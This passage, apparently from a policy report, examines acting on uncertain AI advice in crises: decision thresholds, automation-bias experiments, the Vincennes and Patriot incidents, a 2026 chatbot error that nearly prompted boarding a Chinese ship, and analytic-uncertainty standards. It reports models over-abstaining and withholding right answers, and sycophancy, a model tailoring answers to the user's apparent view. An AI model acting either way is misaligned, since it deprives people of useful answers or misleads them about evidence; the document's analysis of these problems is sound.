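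Officials may also disagree about L. The disagreement matters only if the probability that the advice is right falls between their thresholds. If one official puts L at 1 and another at 3, their thresholds are 50% and 75%, and both should act on advice that is 80% likely to be right.

### When it is worth waiting

Suppose L is 10 again and a patrol aircraft can inspect the ship within an hour. The aircraft reports weapons on 95% of ships that carry them and on 5% of those that don't. The ship has a 10% chance of getting away in the meantime.

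| True probability that the advice is right | Value of boarding now | Value of waiting for the aircraft | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6.70 | 0 | leave the ship alone |
| 80% | −1.20 | 0.59 | wait |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.79 | wait |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.84 | board now |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.89 | board now |

In the 80% row, 80 of every 100 ships carry weapons. The aircraft would correctly report weapons on 76 of them and wrongly on one of the other 20. Boarding those 77 gains 76 − 10 = 66 units, or about 59 after allowing for the ships that get away.

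Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the choice. The aircraft's report couldn't change it if the probability starts at either 30% or 99.9%. From 30%, a report of weapons would raise the probability to 89%, still below the threshold. From 99.9%, a report of no weapons would lower it to 98%, still well above the threshold.

Overconfidence also makes checks look unnecessary. If the system reports 99% when the true probability is 80%, boarding at once seems slightly better than waiting. The navy then skips a check worth 0.59 and boards, which is worth −1.20. The check also has to bring new evidence, not just a second model's reading of the same reports.

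Easy, reversible steps can reduce the harm from delay. If the navy sends a vessel to follow the ship and this cuts the chance of escape from 10% to 1%, waiting becomes the best choice even at 99%, provided that following the ship has very little downside. An emergency manager can call in staff, open shelters or move buses closer before ordering an evacuation.

Some steps are easy to reverse physically but not politically. During the false alarm of June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines. They could switch them off again, but a Soviet observer might already have mistaken the activity for preparations to strike.

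Waiting can be irreversible too. Once the roads flood, for example, people may no longer be able to evacuate. A team that decides to wait should therefore work out the last moment at which acting would still help, and agree beforehand what it will do if no new information has arrived by then.

### When no probability deserves trust

Sometimes nobody can credibly estimate the probability that the advice is right, perhaps because the event has no precedent and experts disagree widely. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. Several decision rules for it need no probabilities, only a list of options, a list of possible outcomes and an estimate of the loss for each combination.

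Suppose a volcano on an island has become restless. The figures below are total losses, including the cost of any evacuation.

| | No eruption | Moderate eruption | Major eruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evacuation | 0 | 40 | 150 | 105 |
| Evacuate the nearest villages | 5 | 8 | 60 | 15 |
| Evacuate the whole district | 20 | 22 | 45 | 20 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means evacuating the district. The choice would be the same even if the chance of a major eruption were one in a million.

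Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is less extreme. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the best option for the outcome that occurred. If the major eruption comes, evacuating only the villages loses 60 and evacuating the district loses 45, so the regret from evacuating only the villages is 15. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is evacuating only the villages.

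A weakness of minimax regret is that its answer can change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. Suppose officials could also evacuate the whole island, at a loss of 30 whatever happens. The largest regret for evacuating the villages doubles to 30, while for the district it stays at 20, so the rule now favours the district. Yet evacuating the district never has the lowest expected loss of the four options, whatever the probabilities. Minimax regret is therefore better for identifying a dangerous option, such as not evacuating at all, than for making the final choice.

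Robust decision-making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, looks for a plan that works acceptably under a wide range of assumptions. Analysts test each plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to cope with them. On the island, evacuating the villages has the lowest expected loss of the four options whenever the chance of a major eruption is between 6% and 42%, however likely a moderate one is. If a model's estimate is 30% and the volcanologists' is 10%, officials don't need to settle which is right.

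The plan would do badly if a major eruption became much more likely, so officials could add a trigger, such as evacuating the whole island if the ground swells beyond a set level. A full analysis takes far longer than most crises allow, so an agency needs to do most of it in advance. The analysis also covers only the outcomes that analysts thought to include.

### The victims of caution

Thresholds, waiting and worst-case rules all make it easier to do nothing, and people die from inaction too. An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives an idea of how much can be lost by being cautious. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 64% right and 36% wrong. When the prompt allowed it to abstain and urged it to be careful, it got 30% of all the questions right and 13% wrong. The change lost about 34 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if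 a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

These rules do count the victims of inaction, as long as someone includes them in the calculation. On the island, doing nothing has by far the largest regret. For the ship, the threshold for acting is lower the more harm the weapons would do. Under these rules, caution is the better choice only when acting wrongly would be worse than failing to act.

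That reply is sound in principle, but officials may not estimate the losses fairly. The passengers of an airliner shot down by mistake are much easier for the public to identify than the people who would have been saved if officials had heeded a warning. Officials who expect more blame for a mistaken attack than for rejecting a correct warning will tend to set L too high.

One safeguard is to estimate the harm from doing nothing as carefully as the harm from acting. Another is to record the advice an agency sets aside during exercises and check how often it was right. *I-CALM* (2026) did this with models, asking for their best guess after each abstention and counting the right answers they had withheld. If advice that fell below a 91% confidence threshold turns out to be right 95% of the time, the system is underconfident and the agency is rejecting advice it should follow.

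## Keeping people from trusting the advice too much or too little

A good action threshold achieves little if the person applying it gives the advice too much or too little weight. For numerical estimates, psychologists calculate that weight from what someone believed before and after hearing the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a rescue planner guesses that there are 100 people in a collapsed building, a system estimates 200, and the planner settles on 130. The planner gave the advice a weight of 30%. If neither the planner nor the system tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination uses:

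best weight = planner's error² ÷ (planner's error² + system's error²)

If the system's typical error is half the planner's, the best weight to give the system's figure is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%, which would cut the planner's typical error by 55%. A weight of 30% would cut it by only 28%, less than the 50% cut from simply adopting the system's figure.

### Why some advice gets more weight than it deserves

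People in a crisis rarely know how large either error is, so they judge advice partly by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 75% to 78%, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On multiple-choice questions, these people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

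Longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them spot errors. Discrimination, or how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. A long, fluent answer is a reasonable sign of expertise in a colleague, who usually needs some knowledge to produce it, but a language model can write one on any subject.

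Precision can mislead in the same way. Software can print "73.4% chance of attack" however poor its data are, and the decimal place makes the figure look carefully measured. If the figure comes from 100 past cases, its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. American reviewers suspected that the KGB's VRYAN score appealed to Soviet leaders for a similar reason.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a system's agreement, because language models can tailor an answer to what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a ship carries weapons and asks a system that is right 80% of the time. If the system answers independently and agrees, the analyst should now be 86% sure. If it would have agreed with anything, the analyst has learned nothing and should stay at 60%. If it repeats the analyst's view half the time and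 answers independently the other half, the analyst should be 69% sure. The analyst sees the same reply in all three cases, so it is better to ask without revealing which answer seems more likely.

Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that these problems will get worse in nuclear crises, because a system that makes fewer routine errors can mislead more convincingly. This prediction isn't based on measurements, but it fits a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

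### Why a person and a system can do worse than the system alone

The rescue planner's result is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with a system did better than people alone (by 0.64) but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). In the breakdown given in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the system and a loss of 0.54 where the system was better.

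The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem has not faded. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the people alone and the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data with only small human checks, and results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one hospital or command post.

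In one of the medical experiments, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A simple example shows what a person must do to improve on a system's advice. Suppose the person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would agree on 66 and be right on 63 of those. They would disagree on the other 34, and the system would be right on 27 of them.

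| How the person handles disagreements | Right corrections accepted | Wrong advice followed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Can often tell who is right | 90% | 30% | 92% |

The result can fall anywhere between 70% and 90%, depending on how willing the person is to follow the system. To get above 90%, the person has to recognise which advice is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in tests of human–AI teams, experts struggled to notice and recover from the AI's mistakes, and that the AI made people perform either slightly better or much worse.

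### Identifying aircraft at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

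People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 getting full marks on both knowledge questions. People also relied on advice more when they had done badly during practice or the picture was harder.

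Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors using only the AI advice on easier pictures, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
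| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted rates, 18.2% and 8.3%, are about double the raw ones mainly because they cover only trials with wrong advice, about half the total. The raw rates, 9.0% and 3.9%, are shares of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but this made little difference, since 143 is already about 18% of half of 1,592. The adjusted rates are the relevant ones for someone who wants to know what happens when a system is wrong.

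The 45% is much harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, people would have rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count of "rejections" seems to include people who were already right, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer, because the table's total of 1,592 is close to the expected number of all trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice matched the person's first answer. The 702 civilians each saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, so there should have been about 1,560 such trials.

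Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their own first answer, even among those who disagreed with correct advice. The similar percentages also don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the advice. The cadets got 77% of practice pictures right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets probably made fewer mistakes for the advice to correct and may have accepted a larger share of those corrections.

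Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their training may not be the reason. The civilians took part three years earlier, most lived outside the United States, and their practice scores were barely better than guessing. Differences in AI knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. A good test record is the right thing to look for in an adviser, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. Cadets also responded almost equally to human and AI advice, so some of their apparent reaction to machines may be a reaction to advice in general.

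Trainee officers can also ignore a system almost completely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers videos of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had labels that looked like the output of recognition software and named objects correctly or incorrectly. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to decisions. The trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could usually see whether the person had a rifle or a camera. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

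### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested what happens when a system with a good record goes wrong. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's during five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

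One group had no AI advice, a second had an AI system that gave reasonable assessments in all four crises, and a third had a system that gave one obviously unreasonable warning. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested low risk, but the system estimated a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

| Experience before the fifth crisis | Launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
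| AI advice, consistently good | 31.4% |
| AI advice, with one failure | 9.1% |

Four good assessments more than tripled the share of people who launched without adequate evidence, from 3 of 34 to 11 of 35. Seeing one failure removed the effect (4 of 44). These groups were small, so a few different decisions would have changed the result a lot. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so the result may reflect trust in any adviser with a good record.

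The thesis also gave the test to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After consistently good advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine out of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. As with any second opinion, a model that checks a warning should not see the first system's conclusion.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The incident is a standard example of people rejecting correct output from a machine. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the ship's Aegis air-defence system identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported it as a descending military one.

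The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that account. The sensor data were accurate and showed the aircraft climbing. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and nobody had advertised that it could, so the crew had to judge what type of aircraft it was.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the crew's mistake began when an operator picked up a real military identification code from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, and matched it to the airliner. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its route crossed a time zone.

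Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14 fighter, one of them kept calling out that it was descending, although the console showed it climbing. Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which the mind rejects data that don't fit what it expects. The officer advising the captain passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was fighting small boats at the same time, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was within ten miles.

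So the Vincennes is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. The crew relied on what other people told them and did not look at the system's altitude reading, so nobody seems to have compared it with their own view and rejected it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought the altitude report was unlikely to have settled the decision, though the head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal.

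The Patriot failures of 2003 were closer to automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, this US Army missile-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the incidents, the Patriot was set to require human approval for each engagement, and an operator approved firing at a misidentified track.

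CSET points out that Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, but the Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, while the Navy taught its Aegis crews to rely on people. Both approaches led to deaths. In each case, the decisive information was wrong, and the people who could have checked it accepted it from a source they trusted.

### Which remedies work

**Practice with planted failures** has the most direct experimental support, although that support comes from the small nuclear-crisis study. Trainers make the system fail during an exercise so that staff learn what a failure looks like. A major advantage over the other remedies is that this takes no time during a crisis, but staff should practise under realistic deadlines.

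Trainees could learn to reject good advice. In the nuclear experiment, the system failed in one of four practice crises. A real system might fail in only one case in 50, so staff trained on the higher rate could become far too suspicious. The final crisis contained only a false warning, so the experiment could not show whether the same people would have dismissed a true one. Exercises should therefore also include cases in which the system is right and most trainees are initially wrong. Trainers should count acceptance of bad advice and rejection of good advice separately, and count rejections only when the advice contradicted the trainee's first answer.

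Warning users that the system may be wrong is not enough. The Australian trainees were warned, and the labels made no measurable difference to their decisions, even when the labels were correct. CSET recommends formal qualification standards for users, with requalification where appropriate, because users' misunderstandings contributed to accidents in each of its case studies, sometimes after a recent change to the system.

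**Showing calibrated confidence** improves people's judgement of the advice, but not always their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues wrote low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of each explanation, then analysed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. People's confidence became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had answered 39% of those questions correctly.

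These participants had to choose an answer, but a commander who learns that advice is doubtful can often wait, send a patrol or call a specialist. Calibrated confidence is therefore probably more useful in practice than it was in the experiment. It also suits short deadlines, because a number or a few words take only a second or two to read. People in a hurry can treat 94% and 99% as the same, so instead of 94%, a display could say "wrong in about 6 of 100 similar cases", if tests support the figure.

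Explaining the AI's advice has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the advice came with an explanation. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the improvement was measured against people working alone, not against the AI alone. An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In one test of clinicians' diagnoses, biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations that might have exposed the bias.

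An explanation is most useful when it points to something the user can check at once. If a system had labelled the aircraft "hostile, because it is descending towards the ship", an officer on the Vincennes could have checked the altitude, but a paragraph about threat patterns would have given the officer nothing to verify. People with little time are likely to skim a long explanation and be reassured by its length, so it should include only the one or two facts that matter most.

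**Forced checks** make users do something before they can accept the advice. The weakest kind is a confirmation button. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with an unclear error message and prompted the operator to press "P" to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so the step gave no protection when a real fault occurred. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. If only one message in 1,000 signals a real danger, someone who always presses the button is right 99.9% of the time and gets no practice in noticing the exception.

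Checks work better when they require new evidence. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. After the Vincennes incident, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, such as a descending altitude, and that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That check would take a few seconds, whereas checking a flight schedule in a dark room was too hard to do reliably in the time available.

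An agency should therefore choose one or two quick checks for each dangerous decision and add none to routine advice. Too many alerts can hide the important one. In 2009, according to CSET, a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots of Air France Flight 447 to recognise that their aircraft had stalled. In some tasks, human intervention increases the danger. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy F/A-18 pilots monitor catapult launches but keep their hands off the control stick, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

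**Recording one's own judgement first** is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is indirect. Every participant in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, so those experiments can't show what difference answering first made. Participants changed about 23% of their answers after seeing the advice. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people saw the model's answer first, and 82% of their answers matched it. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if seeing advice first discourages independent thought.

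The main benefit is that the team can see where the person and the system disagree. In the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, the system is wrong on 3 of the 66 questions on which they agree (5%) and on 7 of the 34 on which they disagree (21%). A team that can investigate only some cases should start with the disagreements. If people see the advice first and move their answers towards it, many of those disagreements disappear.

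Writing an answer down may also make people defend it, which would increase algorithm aversion. Recording a probability as well helps, since someone who wrote "60% hostile" has less to defend than someone who wrote "hostile". If the team has only a minute or two to decide, one member can note a quick judgement from the raw data while another reads the system's advice.

Where the system is clearly better than people at part of a task, dividing the work may be best, instead of having people review everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is a correlation. For example, a damage-assessment system could count collapsed roofs while staff phone local officials to find out who is still inside.

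### What survey experiments can show about real commanders

Survey experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often commanders will make a mistake. The thesis assigned people to different histories of advice, so its results can suggest that a good record increases trust, but they can't show that 31% of officers would launch. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the West Point cadets received a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks for taking part.

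Real commanders could be less prone to automation bias than the participants in the thesis, because high stakes may make them more careful and some may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they could also be more prone to it, because stress and fatigue make it harder to weigh evidence, and a commander may have seen a system work well for years, not just in four practice rounds. Real systems may also draw on thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read, whereas the participants could see all 25 indicators.

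Even the direct effect of time pressure is uncertain. The harder pictures in the aircraft experiments had both shorter deadlines and more hidden features, so either could have made people rely more on the advice. The experiments also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss a danger because the system raises no alarm. Missing a danger could be just as serious for a missile crew or a hospital ward.

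The surveys also tested individuals, while crisis decisions usually involve teams. On the Vincennes, the false altitude report passed through an adviser before it reached the captain, and three other crew members supported it, though perhaps not independently. An online survey can't reproduce those interactions, but an agency can get closer by running the same kind of experiment in its own exercises, with the staff, displays and deadlines it would have in a crisis. It could give some teams a system that works throughout and others one that fails early, then compare how the two groups respond to a late false alarm and a late true one.

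## Passing doubts about the advice up the chain of command

The person who decides in a crisis often doesn't see the system's output. An analyst reads it, writes it up and sends it to a superior, who may summarise it again. Each of them has to leave something out, and doubts are easy to drop because the finding still makes sense without them.

Suppose an intelligence team suspects that a ship is carrying weapons parts. The suspicion is correct only if the ship's cargo list is accurate, a chatbot has correctly identified an obscure item on it, and the item is meant for a weapon rather than ordinary industry. Say the first is 90% likely, the second is 80% likely if the first holds, and the third is 70% likely if both do. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. But because each step is more likely than not, three people could each treat their own step as settled, and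 the commander would read the suspicion as fact.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating (2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*) that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data or failed to ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to trace the data's source.

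### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received an incorrect intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the case in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and all public information about it comes from their anonymous sources.

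Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary. An analyst at US Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation.

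Some of these details have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's count of its sources. Four people described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion.

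CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and how officials found the mistake. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer, so it may have contained a warning that was lost when the analyst had it reformatted, or no warning at all.

The first column of the table follows CNN's account. The other two are inferences about what a careful reader would have wanted to know at each step and how someone could have found out.

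| Step | Doubt that could have been lost | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst enters manifest data into a chatbot | Whether the data were complete and current | Ask the Pacific command what the entry meant and how old it was |
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | Which source supported the identification, and what else the material could be | Show the manifest entry to a nuclear specialist without the chatbot's answer |
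| AI puts the finding into a standard report | That a chatbot had made the identification | Trace every claim to a source other than AI, and label any that have none |
| The report circulates | Whether anyone else had confirmed it | Ask the analyst how many independent sources there were |
| Forces prepare to board and planes take off | That the central claim was still unverified | Examine the original evidence before any aircraft leaves |

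Officials eventually made a check like the last one, but only when a boarding was close. The specialist's reading would probably have been the most useful check, because it directly addresses the question the chatbot got wrong. Asking the same chatbot again would have helped only if its answer varied.

The reformatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. Officers have good reason to trust that format if they associate it with sourcing and review, but it no longer shows that anyone did that work when software can produce it in seconds.

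The case was probably not unique. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Nobody has said how many reports analysts prepared the same way without a mistake, so we can't calculate an error rate from these cases.

Even the news coverage lost some of the uncertainty. Ynet attributed both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) attributed the aircraft to "the two other sources", implying four witnesses instead of three, and credited an analyst with finding the error. The Maritime Executive wrote that the chatbot "made up" its conclusion, although it could have misread genuine data. These slips are minor, but they appeared within only three days, and most made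 the evidence look firmer than it was.

### The school in Minab

In the ship case, a false finding reached commanders too easily, while in the case of a school in Minab, in southern Iran, they never received a correct warning.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them children under 12. Other counts are somewhat lower. The school, which had its own website, was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall had separated the two by 2016.

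The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, the military's optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

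The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If Amnesty's dates are right, the wall was already standing by then, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to look at the picture again and check what the building was now used for.

A record's age is still a useful warning, and a planner can use it to estimate roughly how likely the record is to be right. If 1% of military sites change use each year, the chance that a seven-year-old record is still right is 0.99^7, or 93%. Among 1,000 targets with records that old, about 68 would have changed use. The 1% is only an assumption, and a changed site isn't necessarily civilian, but a list that presents every target as equally certain hides this risk.

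AI's role is disputed. The US campaign relied on Maven, which used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets, but this does not show that Maven selected the school. In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had selected it and whether a person had verified the target. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Livingstone wrote. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven.

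A later account gives AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The headline of this partisan newsletter names only AI.

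The two accounts are compatible. Software can work as its designers intended but rank a target using a record that is wrong, and staff can then trust the ranking instead of checking the record. Former officials make a similar point about the whole war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They say the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

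US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The military has not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

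That upgrade can help only if Maven has access to the record that contains the warning. The Los Angeles Times found at least two intelligence databases that nobody had connected to the target database. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. This seems more promising, since it would bring in new evidence, and the school was easy to find online. But people would still have to investigate the mismatches, and Livingstone reports that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%.

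### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

US intelligence agencies already have a rule meant to stop doubts from disappearing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set it out in *ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards. *ICD 203* tells analysts to report for each major judgement both how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for the judgement.

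Two analysts might both think it 70% likely that a ship is carrying weapons, one based on a photograph and three informants who don't know each other, the other based on a single answer from a chatbot. The second analyst should have much less confidence in the estimate, because one new fact could move it to 20% or 95%. For a commander deciding whether to wait, that difference in confidence can matter more than the estimate itself.

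For likelihood, the directive gives seven standard terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts express confidence separately from likelihood, usually as low, moderate or high. The directive forbids them to put both in the same sentence, since "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" can sound like near-certainty. On 3 October 1979, when a radar wrongly reported a missile off Oregon, NORAD repeatedly said it had high confidence in its system, which could have been misread in the same way.

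The rule grew out of an intelligence failure. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004, after that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

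The standard terms are too coarse for some decisions. "Very likely" covers everything from 80% to 95%, so a navy that requires a probability of 91% before boarding a ship can't tell from the term whether to act. The scale also stops at 1% and 99%. An official responsible for a dam needs to know whether tonight's risk of failure is 0.1% or 0.001%, but the scale has no term for either. When a decision depends on such differences, the analyst should also give a number or a range.

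### How far the rules cover AI output

The directive seems not to have changed to account for AI. The Federation of American Scientists still lists the January 2015 version, written years before chatbots came into general use. A newer directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, covers AI in the intelligence agencies but refers questions of analytic bias to the older one.

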